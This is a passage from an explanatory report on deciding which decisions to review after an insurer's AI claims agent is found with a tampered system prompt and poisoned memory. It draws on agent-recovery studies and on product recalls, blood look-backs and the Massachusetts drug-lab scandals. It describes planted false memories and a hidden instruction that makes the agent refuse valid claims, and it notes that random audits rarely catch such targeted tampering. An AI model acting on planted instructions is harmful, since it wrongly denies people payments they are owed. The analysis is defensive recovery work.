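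| Erasing the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.03 |

Selective re-running corrected the most answers and used 41.8% fewer model calls than the language model's plans. But the recurrence percentages cover only the cases each method corrected, so counting lasting repairs requires combining the two columns. Tracing with selective re-running corrected 128 of 150 cases, but the fault came back in 34, leaving 94 lasting repairs. The same calculation gives about 102 for the language model's plans and 117 for the version that re-ran everything it could. An insurer whose agent returns to work the next morning should care more about lasting repairs, and it can probably accept four times as many model calls to get them.

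The type of fault made a large difference. Of the 34 recurrences, 25 involved stale memories, which the agent had kept when it should have deleted or updated them. Planted false memories are closer to tampering, and the method corrected 34 of the 42 cases involving them, with no recurrence. This is encouraging for an insurer that has found a planted note, though 42 artificial cases is a small sample.

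One travel case shows why it matters to follow a fault into later notes. A memory belonging to another user listed the airline for a booked flight as Qantas instead of ANA, and a summary of the booking repeated the error. The language model's plan corrected the immediate answer but missed the summary, so the error reappeared. The tracing method also replaced the summary. A repair that deleted Note 1 but left Note 2 in place would fail in the same way as the language model's plan.

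The experiment hardly tested the cleaning of memories that the agent had derived from other memories. The trace reached 143 of these, and the support check cleared 141. The software quarantined none of the 143. Perhaps most of them were harmless, or perhaps the loose rule let bad ones through, but it's impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

The ranking also depends on the model used. The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When Wang and colleagues repeated them with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, tracing corrected 73.3% of cases and the language model's plans corrected 74.0%, a difference of one case. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 66.0% and 61.3%. Tracing had the lower recurrence rate with both models, at 9.1% against 10.8% with Gemini and 6.1% against 19.6% with Qwen. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

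Another 50 cases came from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark for agents with long-term memory. Most contained two to four planted falsehoods, which often reinforced one another. In one case, three memories contained the same wrong label for a button on a web page. The language model's plan deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong label. Across the 50 cases, tracing corrected 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method and 26.0% for the language model's plans. The fault came back in 5.9% of the cases that tracing had corrected. Wang and colleagues caution against treating either set of results as a forecast for agents in real use.

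The experimenters also gave every method in these tests a large advantage by telling it which memories were faulty. An insurer would have to identify the faulty memories itself, perhaps among thousands of notes. The tracing method also needs an agent that logs what it reads and writes. If the log omits a link, the trace will miss the damage beyond it. If the log includes a false link, reviewers will redo sound work.

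### When the tampering is upstream of every decision

Tracing works well from a false note because the agent reads that note only occasionally. If the hidden instruction was in the system prompt, which the model receives every time, tracing links it to all 60,000 decisions in the window, whether or not it altered them, and the insurer could already identify those decisions by date.

The trace would also lead from the tampered prompt to every note the agent saved in its memory during those 200 days, and to every later decision that drew on one of those notes. Most of the notes are probably accurate, but the insurer can't tell from the graph which ones are.

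Checking for independent support also becomes harder. In the scheme that Wang and colleagues use, a lookup's result inherits the status of the plan that led to it. If the tampered prompt influenced every plan, no lookup in the agent's log would count as clean, not even the one showing that a policy had lapsed. The insurer can fetch the policy record again without the agent, but it would have to do so for each refusal, and only some refusals rest on a fact that is so easy to confirm.

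The number of decisions that tracing marks depends heavily on where the tampering was. Suppose the hidden instruction was in a separate file on outside repair firms, which the agent opens only when a claim names one. Tracing would then mark 3,000 decisions instead of 60,000. A doctored price list or a single changed permission could narrow the search in the same way. The insurer can narrow the search like this only if its logs record which files the agent opened for each case. An organisation that puts all its guidance into one long system prompt can't do so.

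Kim and colleagues recognised the same limit in RETRO. If an intrusion with wide effects went unnoticed for long, RETRO would have to re-run large parts of the system and ask the user to settle many conflicts. They assumed that administrators would notice such an intrusion quickly, because an intruder who makes sweeping changes runs a greater risk of discovery. The assumption fails for a tampered line in a system prompt, which is present in every case but may alter very few outcomes.

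If the system prompt was tampered with, the insurer can use tracing to find which notes to quarantine and which later decisions to add to the list. But it has to examine the cases or rerun them, as WARP did with web requests, to tell which decisions the tampering altered.

### What existing agents can undo

Few agent systems offer even the basic tools for this work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and recorded which stages of memory management each covered. Retrieving stored information was covered in 269 of them. Rollback, which means reversing the decisions and effects that a bad record caused, was covered in 27, fewer than any other stage.

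Even that count is generous, because it combines operations of very different difficulty. Some of the 27 works restore a stored fact, and others unwind a task that the agent has only partly finished. Fewer still undo a payment or another effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues conclude that most of the systems they surveyed would have "no bounded set of decisions to repair" after acting on a poisoned record. They attribute this to agents not recording, when they act, which stored information led to the action. Without that information, nobody can later identify the decisions that the poisoned record influenced.

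Researchers have also paid much less attention to recovery than to attacks. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair material derived from bad stored data, or on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. They also point out that blocking one harmful action doesn't repair its cause. Recovery may get less attention partly because it is harder to demonstrate. One success proves that an attack works, but a convincing recovery has to rule out every route by which the bad data could return.

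Many working agents come with some kind of undo feature. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real work, from 38 systems that are mostly for programming. Only 19 reports describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear. Rollback succeeded fully in one of the 15 reports that involved it. One user of the programming agent Aider lost their own unsaved work when undoing a bad edit. In another tool, Kilo Code, the undo command reversed the main agent's changes but not those of the agents working under it.

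These numbers can't be read as failure rates, because most of the reports come from public issue trackers on GitHub, where people post when something has gone wrong and have no reason to post after a successful undo. Comparing the features is more informative. Logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use them to work out what had happened and fix it themselves. None of the 38 systems had a built-in way to offset an action already taken in the outside world.

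Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of an agent's earlier state, can create new errors because the checkpoint may cover the agent's conversation but not its files, or the other way round. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, give the example of an agent that repairs a faulty file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If someone then restores the old file but keeps the newer conversation, the agent has a faulty file and a record that it passed, both genuine but from different times.

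Wu and colleagues tested five systems in 1,735 runs, restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint in each. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint had left out something that mattered to the rest of the task. In 28%, it combined contradictory parts from different moments. One system, E2B, avoided both problems by saving the agent's entire working environment at once, but restoring that environment cannot undo changes in outside systems such as a bank or a mailbox.

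The insurer could run into the same trouble. If engineers restore the agent's memory from a backup made 200 days ago, the agent loses its notes of claims it has since paid. It might then mistake a paid claim for a new one and pay it again. Wu and colleagues tested 96 tasks with lasting outside effects, such as payments and messages, and interrupted each one between acting and saving the record. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks. When it saved the record first, recovery went wrong in 93, usually because the agent skipped an action it had never taken.

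Lonkar therefore recommends that staff test the rollback procedure in advance and keep copies of the memory and the matching tool versions as well as the old prompt. An insurer that hasn't done this could still avoid wiping 200 days of notes. It could quarantine everything the agent has saved since the last known good configuration, let the agent work without those notes, and readmit each one after somebody has checked it against the original claim.

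## How do product recalls and scientific look-back reviews decide what to include?

Blood banks routinely quarantine everything suspect and release each item once somebody has cleared it, as the insurer would do with its agent's notes. Manufacturers that recall food or cars also have to set the scope before they fully understand the fault. Some have set it badly, and the insurer can learn at least as much from their mistakes as from the official rules.

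### Lot codes and configuration versions

A food company usually recalls one or more lots, rather than a single can or everything it has ever made. A lot is a batch that a factory makes under the same conditions and marks with one code. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees these recalls. Its *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) recommends codes that link each lot to its production data, because they help a firm define and limit a recall. If a product has no code, the firm describes the affected goods by the dates it distributed them.

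The insurer's 200-day exposure window is that kind of date range. If the insurer had saved a hash of the configuration with every decision, it could use the configuration version as its lot code. Suppose its records showed four versions during the window.

| Version | Days in use | Decisions | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–60 | 18,000 | Absent |
| B | 61–110 | 15,000 | Absent |
| C | 111–160 | 15,000 | Present |
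| D | 161–200 | 12,000 | Present |

An intruder created version C by adding the instruction. The insurer's staff then created version D in a routine update to the prompt and left the instruction in because they didn't notice it. A search limited to unauthorised versions would miss the 12,000 decisions made under version D. The insurer can cut the candidate decisions from 60,000 to 27,000 by comparing the stored text of all four versions.

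This works for the parts of the configuration that change only when someone releases an update, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions. An agent's memory may change with every claim, so a single hash of the whole configuration would put nearly every decision in its own lot. The insurer has to hash the memory separately and trace false notes through the agent's log.

Lot codes also help people outside the company. FDA says shops can use them to separate affected goods from sound ones, and consumers can use them to check what they have at home. An insurer could likewise print a short version code on every decision letter, so that a broker or claimant could later check it against a published list.

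A recall also has a depth, which is how far down the supply chain it goes. Under the federal recall rules, which Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 7* reprints, a recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to shops, or reach the people who use the product, depending on the hazard and how widely the goods have spread. Similarly, the insurer may have passed a refusal to its pricing team, to the claimant's broker and to a fraud database that other insurers use. If it corrects only its own claims file, any copies it passed on will stay uncorrected.

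### How a recall grows

The FDA advises firms not to wait for an investigation to finish before starting a recall, and to plan for the recall to expand. On 8 November 2025, the infant formula company ByHeart recalled two lots after 13 babies in ten US states fell ill with botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning. Three days later, it recalled everything it had on the market.

FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) gives the reasons for expanding the recall, including more sick babies, additional lot codes and a preliminary positive test on an opened can. Of the 36 babies treated for botulism since August who had consumed any powdered formula, 15 had consumed ByHeart's, which made up about 1% of US formula sales. Testing later found the bacterium in an unopened can from a third lot, which the first recall had left out. Investigators had not established the root cause by late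 February 2026, when the outbreak was over, so a company that waited for a root cause before recalling the formula would have left it on sale throughout the outbreak.

The recall of Takata's airbags, the largest vehicle recall in US history, took more than a decade to reach its full size. The faulty part was the inflator, a metal canister of propellant that fills the airbag in a crash. Some inflators burst and threw shrapnel at the car's occupants. The table draws on *Takata Recall List* (2014) for the early stages and on US government announcements for the rest.

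| Date | Size of the recall | Cause, as then understood |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 vehicles | Poor manufacturing at one plant |
| June 2009 | 440,000 more vehicles | The same |
| April–May 2013 | 1.9 million more vehicles, from five makers | Production faults, possibly including moisture |
| November 2014 | 8.1 million vehicles listed, from nine makers | Production faults or humid climates |
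| May 2015 | Nearly 34 million vehicles | Propellant that can degrade over time |
| May 2016 | 28.8 million inflators, with 35–40 million to follow | Age, moisture and changes in temperature |
| January 2021 | About 67 million inflators | The same |

*U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015) gives the 2015 figure and reports that Takata had only then acknowledged a defect. At each stage, the scope of the recalls depended on the suspected cause. While engineers blamed one plant in Washington state, Honda recalled only driver airbags. When suspicion turned to humid climates, several carmakers limited their recalls to certain regions.

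In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, confirmed that the propellant itself broke down with age, moisture and heat. The recall then expanded to every front airbag inflator that used this propellant without a drying agent (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016).

The insurer could make the same mistake by treating the planted line as the whole problem. If the intruder got in with an administrator's stolen password, the review should cover everything that password could change, such as the agent's memory and price lists. Some car owners had received replacement inflators of the same faulty type, and NHTSA's *Takata Recall Expansion* scheduled those for recall by the end of 2019. Restoring an agent from a backup that already contains the hidden instruction would be much the same error.

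NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires American car makers to file a written report within five working days of the decision that a safety defect exists. The maker must identify the vehicles that may have the defect, explain how it chose them, and describe how they differ from similar vehicles it left out. It must also give the number of vehicles that may be defective and, separately, its estimate of the percentage that are. The maker can add details once it has confirmed them, and must correct the population or the total within five working days of receiving new information.

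The insurer's first report could be just as short. It would list the 27,000 decisions made under versions C and D and say that the share of wrong ones is not yet known. It would exclude versions A and B because their stored text does not contain the instruction. If reviewers later estimate that 2% of the decisions, or about 540, were wrong, the population should stay at 27,000 because the estimate doesn't identify which ones.

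### Going back past the last clean test

When a regular blood donor tests positive for HIV, the blood bank must trace that person's earlier donations. The American rule, as published by FindLaw, gives it three days to search its records. The search normally goes back to 12 months before the donor's most recent negative test. If a donor tested negative on 1 June 2025 and positive on 1 December, the blood bank looks for donations made since 1 June 2024. If a test detects the virus directly while the donor still has no antibodies, the search can be shortened to the 12 months before that test.

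The blood bank quarantines any of this blood that is still usable and tells hospitals to do the same. It runs further tests on the positive donation and has 45 days to pass on the results. The blood bank and hospitals then release, relabel or destroy the quarantined blood, depending on the results. If the tests confirm HIV, a hospital must make reasonable attempts within 12 weeks to notify the patients who received the earlier donations, or their doctors. If a patient has died, the hospital notifies a relative or legal representative.

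Under calibration rules, the review goes back only to the last good check. The blood rule goes back further because a recently infected person can test negative, so the last clean test may have been wrong. Whether the insurer needs a similar margin depends on how it checked the agent. If engineers compared the whole configuration with a signed copy, the review can start from the date of that comparison. If they only ran some invented claims through the agent, it could have passed even though its configuration had already been tampered with. The insurer would then need a margin, and would have to use judgement to set its length because it has no equivalent of the medical knowledge behind the blood rule's 12 months.

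The insurer can also quarantine decisions without knowing which ones were wrong. It can hold approved payments that it has not yet sent, pause the recovery of disputed money and stop its pricing software from using the suspect refusals.

Tracing blood depends on old records. In 2007 the FDA introduced a similar look-back for hepatitis C and extended the period for keeping records to ten years. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, requires an agent's logs to be kept for at least six months.

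### What evidence lets a case out

Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston analysed samples from drug trials, and drug companies used the results in their applications to the FDA. On 26 July 2011, the FDA told those companies that they might have to repeat or confirm studies that Cetero had conducted between April 2005 and June 2010. Two inspections and Cetero's own investigation had found falsified documents and manipulated samples.

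CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'* puts the number of studies at 1,780. Cetero attributed the misconduct to six chemists and argued that it had not lasted the whole five years, but the FDA still started with the whole period.

Inspectors found the strongest evidence by comparing the laboratory's records with data from the electronic cards that staff used to enter the building. FDA (2010) reported at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which technicians arrived only after the documented start of their work. People who falsify a laboratory notebook may not think to alter the door records, or may not have access to them. An insurer that distrusts its agent's log could similarly use records that the intruder probably couldn't reach, such as the model supplier's copies of past requests.

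FDA later divided the five years into three periods, which it set out in FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*.

| When Cetero did the study | What the drug company had to do |
|---|---|
| April 2005 to February 2008 | Reanalyse the samples, or repeat the study |
| March 2008 to August 2009 | Have an independent auditor verify the data |
| September 2009 to mid-June 2010 | Nothing further |

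The notice gives no reason for the dates, although the last period begins two months after the end of the door-card findings. For the middle period, FDA required the auditors to be independent of both Cetero and the drug company, follow a plan that FDA supplied, and examine all of Cetero's work on each study instead of a sample. They had to have access to all the raw data. Drug companies also had to send FDA every audit report, so they couldn't withhold unfavorable ones.

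An insurer could divide its window in the same way. An independent reviewer may be able to clear decisions by checking the logs where they are complete, but somebody has to decide the claims again where the logs are missing or unreliable. Cetero's clients could reanalyse old samples only if they had adequate evidence that the samples had remained stable in storage, and otherwise had to repeat the study. Likewise, the insurer can't rerun a claim if it no longer has the claimant's photographs.

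In a more recent case, FDA decided what to include based on the type of work. Raptim Research, a company near Mumbai, ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug behaves like the original. FDA told the company it had found nearly identical results for skin samples in different studies, which made the data look falsified.

In March 2025, FDA announced that it would not accept any of Raptim's in vitro studies, which are done outside the body (FDA, 2025). Companies that needed those results for approval had to repeat the work elsewhere. FDA said it would judge Raptim's in vivo studies, which use living subjects, case by case. FDA did not have to prove that a particular in vitro study was false, and wrote in its letter to makers of generic drugs that it had "no reason to believe" that any of the in vitro data were reliable.

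FDA lists six research companies as subjects of such notices between 2011 and 2025. The problem has since appeared in medical devices. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) reports a notice of 25 June 2026 in which FDA described an increase in unreliable data from outside testing laboratories. FDA said it had been unable to authorise devices whose applications relied on those data.

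Takata faced a similar burden of proof over its inflators with a drying agent. NHTSA left them out of the 2016 recall expansion, and none had been reported to burst because of degraded propellant, but Takata still had to prove them safe by the end of 2019 or face a possible recall. NHTSA later refused petitions from General Motors, Ford and Mazda arguing that defects in certain Takata inflators were inconsequential for safety. The refusals added about 5.9 million General Motors vehicles and 2.7 million Fords to the recall.

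ByHeart's customers could not rely on a negative test either. FDA warned that the bacterium is hard to detect in formula and told parents not to use the product whatever the test result. Similarly, the insurer cannot clear a configuration version because it decided one test claim correctly. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the decisions were sound, just as a lack of burst inflators is weak evidence that the inflators are safe.

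### Which decisions come first

Once FDA has identified a product, a committee of its scientists assesses the danger. The committee considers any injuries so far, existing conditions that could expose people to the hazard, which groups are most vulnerable, how serious and how likely the hazard is, and its immediate and long-term consequences. FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes, defined in the eCFR. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts for an insurer.

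| Class | Danger from the product | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Refused repairs leave a family without heating in winter |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | A driver pays for a hire car during a wrongful delay |
| III | Harm is unlikely | A claim is underpaid by a few pounds |

Even a Class III product is under recall. The class affects how urgently the firm acts and how much it does, so the insurer shouldn't drop decisions from the list because their severity is low. It should also assign the classes before it knows which decisions were wrong. Otherwise, the family without heating would wait through the winter in the same queue as everyone else.

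NHTSA ranked Takata's inflators by the age of the car and the local climate so that the most dangerous ones, older inflators in hot, humid places, could be replaced first. Under its schedule, a 2010 car entered the recall in May 2016 in Florida, at the end of 2017 in Ohio and at the end of 2018 in Maine.

FDA's rules also take into account how obvious the fault is to the consumer and how much of the product remains unused. Both factors apply to an AI agent's decisions, because a hidden instruction is not obvious to claimants and an approved payment that has not gone out is like unused product. The insurer should deal with such payments early.

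### Checking that the recall worked

Shops can keep selling a product after its recall is announced. ByHeart recalled all its formula on 11 November 2025, but CBS News' *FDA warns 4 major retailers about failure to quickly stop sales* (2025) describes FDA letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons, whose shops kept selling it for days or weeks. Walmart said it sold none after blocking the product at its tills. A Target shop in New Hampshire sold some on 16 November despite an electronic block on the sales code, and one in Arkansas offered a $2 discount on it.

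Firms therefore carry out effectiveness checks, in which they contact the businesses or people who should have received the recall notice and find out whether they acted on it. The recall plan specifies what share to contact: everyone at Level A, between 10% and 100% at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D, and no one at Level E. About 1,350 of the insurer's 27,000 candidate decisions name an outside repair firm. A Level C check on those claimants would mean contacting 135 people, and a Level D check 27. These checks establish whether the correction reached people, but not whether the original decision was right.

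The firm also sends FDA regular status reports. According to CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 7.53*, these list the number of recipients notified, how many did and didn't reply, the quantity of goods accounted for, and the results of the checks. An insurer that reported only how many letters it had sent would omit most of this information.

The last part of a recall can be slow, as it was with Takata's air bags. Six years after the first recall, which covered 3,940 cars, Honda had completed 62.8% of it. At the end of 2017, none of the 12 makers with vehicles in the three most urgent groups had met the deadline for repairing them all. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reported that about 50 million of the 67 million inflators had been repaired or otherwise accounted for, leaving around 17 million.

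The insurer should do better than a carmaker, because it can correct a refusal in its own files without waiting for the customer, whereas a car owner has to bring in the car. But it still needs to check for copies of the refusal, because a fraud database that kept one would be in the same position as the shop in New Hampshire.

### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

Goods from one lot come from the same process and tend to share its faults, but often not every item is defective. ByHeart reported the bacterium in six of 36 samples, and car makers have to estimate the share of defective vehicles because it is often below 100%. The main difference from an attack on an AI agent is that an intruder can aim an instruction at a few people, while nobody chose which cans of formula to contaminate. Investigators can therefore learn something about the unopened cans by testing a random sample.

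Suppose instead that the hidden instruction named 12 claimants. A random check of 100 of the 27,000 decisions would miss all 12 about 96% of the time. The intruder might also choose people who seldom complain, or avoid the types of claim that auditors usually examine. Reviewers could still use the configuration version to limit the search, since all 12 refusals happened under version C or D, but it would not help them find those refusals among the other decisions made under the same versions.

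If engineers can read the planted text, they can include its target in the definition of the unit and start with the 1,350 claims that name an outside firm. The other 25,650 should stay on the list at a lower priority until somebody has ruled out a second instruction or a trigger phrase. The insurer should also report the estimated share of wrong decisions separately for each group, because the share among claims that name an outside firm is much higher than the 2% average.

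Recalling too much also does less harm with goods. A parent who throws away a safe can of formula loses the price of the can, and a driver who gets an unnecessary new inflator loses an afternoon. Reversing a correct decision can do much more harm. The agent refused 810 of the 1,350 claims, and 270 of those refusals were right. An insurer that reversed every refusal would pay 270 bad claims along with the 540 good ones.

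FDA's definition of a recall includes corrections as well as removals, and a correction can be as mild as inspecting a product or monitoring patients. The insurer could likewise include all 810 refusals by default, reopen each file, and reverse only the refusals that turn out to be wrong.

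## How did Massachusetts courts deal with tens of thousands of tainted convictions?

An insurer with enough staff could reopen 810 refusals in a few weeks, but Massachusetts courts had to decide what to do about more than 20,000 people whose drug convictions relied on the work of one dishonest chemist. Reviewing every case would have taken more lawyers than the state could supply, and overturning every conviction would also have cleared people who were guilty. Two similar scandals followed, at a second drug laboratory and in the office that maintained breath-testing devices for the police. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, chose a different remedy for each of the three scandals.

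### One chemist and 40,000 cases

Annie Dookhan began work in November 2003 at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for the police. Allegations about her work surfaced in June 2011, she resigned the following March, and she confessed on 28 August 2012. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described her misconduct in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017). For two or three years she had been "dry labbing", which meant grouping samples that looked alike, testing a few and reporting results for all of them. She had also forged a colleague's initials, falsified the reports meant to show that her testing machine worked, and deliberately contaminated samples, turning some negative ones positive.

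Dookhan had tested samples in more than 40,000 cases. The number was so high because she reported results much faster than any other chemist in the laboratory, which should have made her managers suspicious. After a 15-month investigation, the state's inspector general concluded that she was the only wrongdoer. But the laboratory was unaccredited and trained its chemists poorly, and its directors had played down warnings from her co-workers.

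A task force started with people who were in custody, awaiting trial, or on probation or parole, because they had the most to lose and needed to be notified immediately. By December 2012 it had identified about 10,000 of them. It also produced the longer list of about 40,000 cases.

Nobody could tell which of the 40,000 test results were sound. Dookhan acknowledged that she might not be able to distinguish the samples she had tested properly from the ones she hadn't. Her certificates couldn't be used to separate them either, because she had reported untested samples as tested. Even if she had testified truthfully in every case, her testimony probably would not have shown which results were sound.

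### What defendants no longer had to prove

Many of the defendants had pleaded guilty, often after seeing a certificate that identified the substance as an illegal drug. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the court adopted a two-part test from an earlier federal case for withdrawing a plea. The defendant must show that serious misconduct by government agents came before the plea, and that it influenced the decision to plead guilty.

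Defendants found it nearly impossible to prove misconduct in their own cases, so the court adopted a conclusive presumption, a rule that treats something as proved and allows no evidence against it. A defendant only had to show that Dookhan had signed the certificate, as the chemist who ran the main test or the one who confirmed it. The court attributed her misconduct to the government even though there was no sign that any prosecutor had known of it.

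Defendants still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known about Dookhan's misconduct. The court kept this requirement because defendants have access to evidence about their own decisions, even though they could not find out what happened in the laboratory. Similarly, an insurer's customers can't see the agent's instructions, but they can produce photographs of a damaged ceiling.

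Two rulings in 2016 settled who the presumption covered. *Commonwealth v. Francis* extended it to people convicted by juries that had seen one of Dookhan's certificates. *Commonwealth v. Ruffin* excluded people who had pleaded guilty before she signed the certificate in their case, even if she was working at the laboratory at the time, because her misconduct could not have affected their pleas. By the same reasoning, an insurer can leave a refusal from Monday out of its review if its agent first read the false note on Tuesday.

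Many defendants still had a good reason not to come forward. Suppose prosecutors had charged a man with trafficking, which carried a mandatory minimum sentence, and dropped that charge when he pleaded guilty to possession. If he won a new trial, they could bring the trafficking charge back, and he might go to prison for longer than he had the first time.

The court removed that risk in 2015, in the first of its two *Bridgeman* rulings. If a defendant won a new trial because of Dookhan, prosecutors could not bring a charge more serious than the original conviction, and the judge could not impose a harsher sentence. An insurer that invites customers to have refused claims reviewed could similarly promise that they won't lose a partial payment by asking for the rest.

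The three defendants who brought the *Bridgeman* case asked the court to cancel all the affected convictions at once, which courts call a global remedy. The Committee for Public Counsel Services, the state agency that provides lawyers for people who can't afford them, joined the request. In 2015 the court declined to order a global remedy "at this time".

### A list that took four years and a letter that failed

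The agency could not offer its help until it knew who the defendants were. District attorneys, the elected local prosecutors, could identify them, but three of the seven districts involved had not supplied their case numbers when the court ruled in 2015. The complete lists arrived in May 2016, nearly four years after the confession. To produce them, court staff extracted every drug case from 2003 to June 2011, and prosecutors picked out those in which Dookhan had tested the evidence.

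The lists covered more than 20,000 people and about 24,500 cases. Prosecutors thought they included too many people, and the defence thought they left some out. The court didn't try to settle the exact number, because even on the prosecutors' figures, close to 20,000 people might be entitled to relief.

In September 2016 the district attorneys sent 20,916 letters through a contractor. The mailing had already begun when a justice of the court invited them to hold off. The post office returned 5,767 letters, and the contractor found second addresses for only 964 of them. It had no address for another 1,006 defendants. By 24 October, defendants had filed 20 motions for relief, about one for every thousand letters. Prosecutors in Suffolk, the district that includes Boston, had moved to drop another 175 cases after people telephoned or walked in.

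The prosecutors took the low response as a sign that most people did not want to revisit that part of their lives. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court was sceptical, because a drug conviction goes on doing harm long after the sentence ends. It can lead to deportation, to the loss of public housing, a professional licence or student aid, and to a much longer sentence for a later offence.

The court blamed the letter instead. The envelope bore the name of a claims company and a Philadelphia post office box, so it looked like junk mail. The letter mentioned Dookhan's misconduct and the promise of no greater punishment, but it did not adequately explain the presumption in the defendants' favour or what they would still have to show. It also failed to mention their right to a lawyer, free if they could not afford one. It referred them for help to their original lawyer, whose details they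 could get from the court clerk, or to the office that had prosecuted them.

The Spanish version was worse. The translator had translated "vacated", the legal term for a cancelled conviction, as a verb for moving out of a building. According to a qualified interpreter, the phrase for the criminal clerk's office described a clerk who was a violent felon.

### Should the court cancel every conviction?

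After the letters failed, the defence again asked for a global remedy, in one of two forms. The court could vacate every conviction and dismiss the cases with prejudice, which would bar prosecutors from bringing those charges again. Or it could vacate the convictions without prejudice and give prosecutors a year to retry whichever cases they chose.

They argued mainly that there weren't enough lawyers for the thousands of people who would ask for one at the same time if a proper notice worked. Private lawyers who took these cases earned $53 an hour in the lower courts and could bill no more than 1,650 hours a year. If each motion took ten hours, 20,000 motions would occupy 121 lawyers for a full year, with no time for other clients.

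The district attorneys replied that the existing process was fair and that demand for it was clearly low. They also argued that dismissal without prejudice could hurt the people it was supposed to help, because someone who had finished a sentence years ago and never sought relief might be summoned to a new trial and risk arrest for failing to appear.

The court rejected both the prosecutors' plan to carry on as before and the two forms of the global remedy. It agreed that some defendants might not want their cases reopened. Dismissing every case with prejudice would assume that Dookhan's misconduct had influenced every plea, which the court had refused to assume in *Scott*. It would also be unfair to people who had already won new trials and been convicted again on sound evidence, since their cases had not been dismissed this way. The court called dismissal with prejudice a last resort and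 did not think a chemist's misconduct, without any by prosecutors, was enough to justify it.

But the court also accepted that a review could be too slow to be just, warning that a remedy "perfect in theory is not perfect in fact" if it takes too long or overwhelms the courts. It called all the alternatives poor and kept case-by-case review, but changed who had to do the work.

### The protocol of 2017

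The ruling, usually called *Bridgeman II*, came on 18 January 2017. It gave each district attorney 90 days to sort every case on the lists into three letters. The first listed people who had pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed the drug certificate, the second listed convictions the prosecutor would dismiss with prejudice, and the third listed convictions the prosecutor wanted to keep.

To keep a conviction, the prosecutor had to certify that, without Dookhan's work, there was enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was the drug in the charge. The evidence could be a new test of the original sample, a positive police field test, or an admission the defendant made before Dookhan signed. An insurer would also need this stricter kind of check for independent support. The court compared its approach with one from New Jersey, where prosecutors had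 to list their untainted evidence in drink-driving cases after a police officer falsified a breath test.

Defendants whose convictions prosecutors wanted to keep would get a better letter within another 30 days, after a justice had approved its wording and envelope. The letter would give a telephone number for defence advice and include a stamped return envelope and a form with a box to tick if they wanted a lawyer. If a letter came back undelivered, the defendant's last lawyer would try to find them, and the justice could have a note added to their probation record so that they would receive the notice if they returned to court. A conviction would stay in place if the defendant didn't respond.

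The defender agency then had 60 days to find a lawyer for each person who qualified. If it could not do so despite its best efforts, the justice could vacate the conviction and dismiss the case without prejudice.

These rules gave prosecutors good reasons to drop cases. Prosecutors had to pay for the new notices, and the court noted that they could lower the cost by keeping fewer convictions. Most of the cases were also minor. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts found that about 62% were for possession alone, and nearly all of the defendants had already served their sentences.

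Justice Hines dissented and would have dismissed every case with prejudice. She argued that the plan depended on the goodwill of prosecutors, who could have dropped these cases at any time in the previous four years and mostly had not. She also thought they were very unlikely to review 24,000 cases in 90 days. Because most defendants had finished their sentences, she saw little risk to public safety in dismissing the cases at once.

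Justice Lenk, joined by Justice Budd, supported the protocol but shared the frustration. She wrote that the system had dealt with fewer than 2,000 cases in five years, and added, "We cannot go on this way." She wanted prosecutors to drop at least every simple possession case in which the defendant had served the sentence.

In April 2017 the prosecutors gave up 21,587 cases, about 88% of the number on their lists, and the court dismissed them with prejudice. Hines had been too pessimistic about the deadline, but the result was close to the one she wanted. The court had refused to throw out the convictions as a group, but most were dismissed within three months once prosecutors had to justify keeping each one.

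### The second laboratory

The state's laboratory in Amherst had only four employees. One of them, the chemist Sonja Farak, transferred there from the Hinton laboratory in August 2004. Within months she was taking drugs from the refrigerator that held the laboratory's standards, which are samples of known substances that chemists use to test unknown ones. She started with a large bottle of methamphetamine oil and was soon drinking from it every morning. By early 2009 she had nearly emptied it, and she added water to hide the loss from an audit.

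Farak then moved on to the standards for other drugs, including amphetamine, ketamine and cocaine, and began stealing from the samples that police sent in. She changed records on the laboratory's computer so that the samples she wanted came to her. If she took some of a sample before a colleague tested it, she lowered the recorded weight, then restored the original figure before the police collected it. She replaced stolen cocaine with baking soda, soap or candle wax. In 2012 she also cut open bags that colleagues had tested and sealed. A co-worker noticed that two samples were missing in January 2013, and police arrested Farak two days later.

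The state attorney general's office at first assumed that her misconduct had lasted about six months. Officers searching her car had found papers from her addiction treatment that showed she had been stealing drugs at work since at least 2011. Lawyers in the office knew about these papers but did not give them to the defendants challenging their convictions. One of the lawyers, who had not looked at the file, wrote to a judge that the office had reviewed it and disclosed everything in it.

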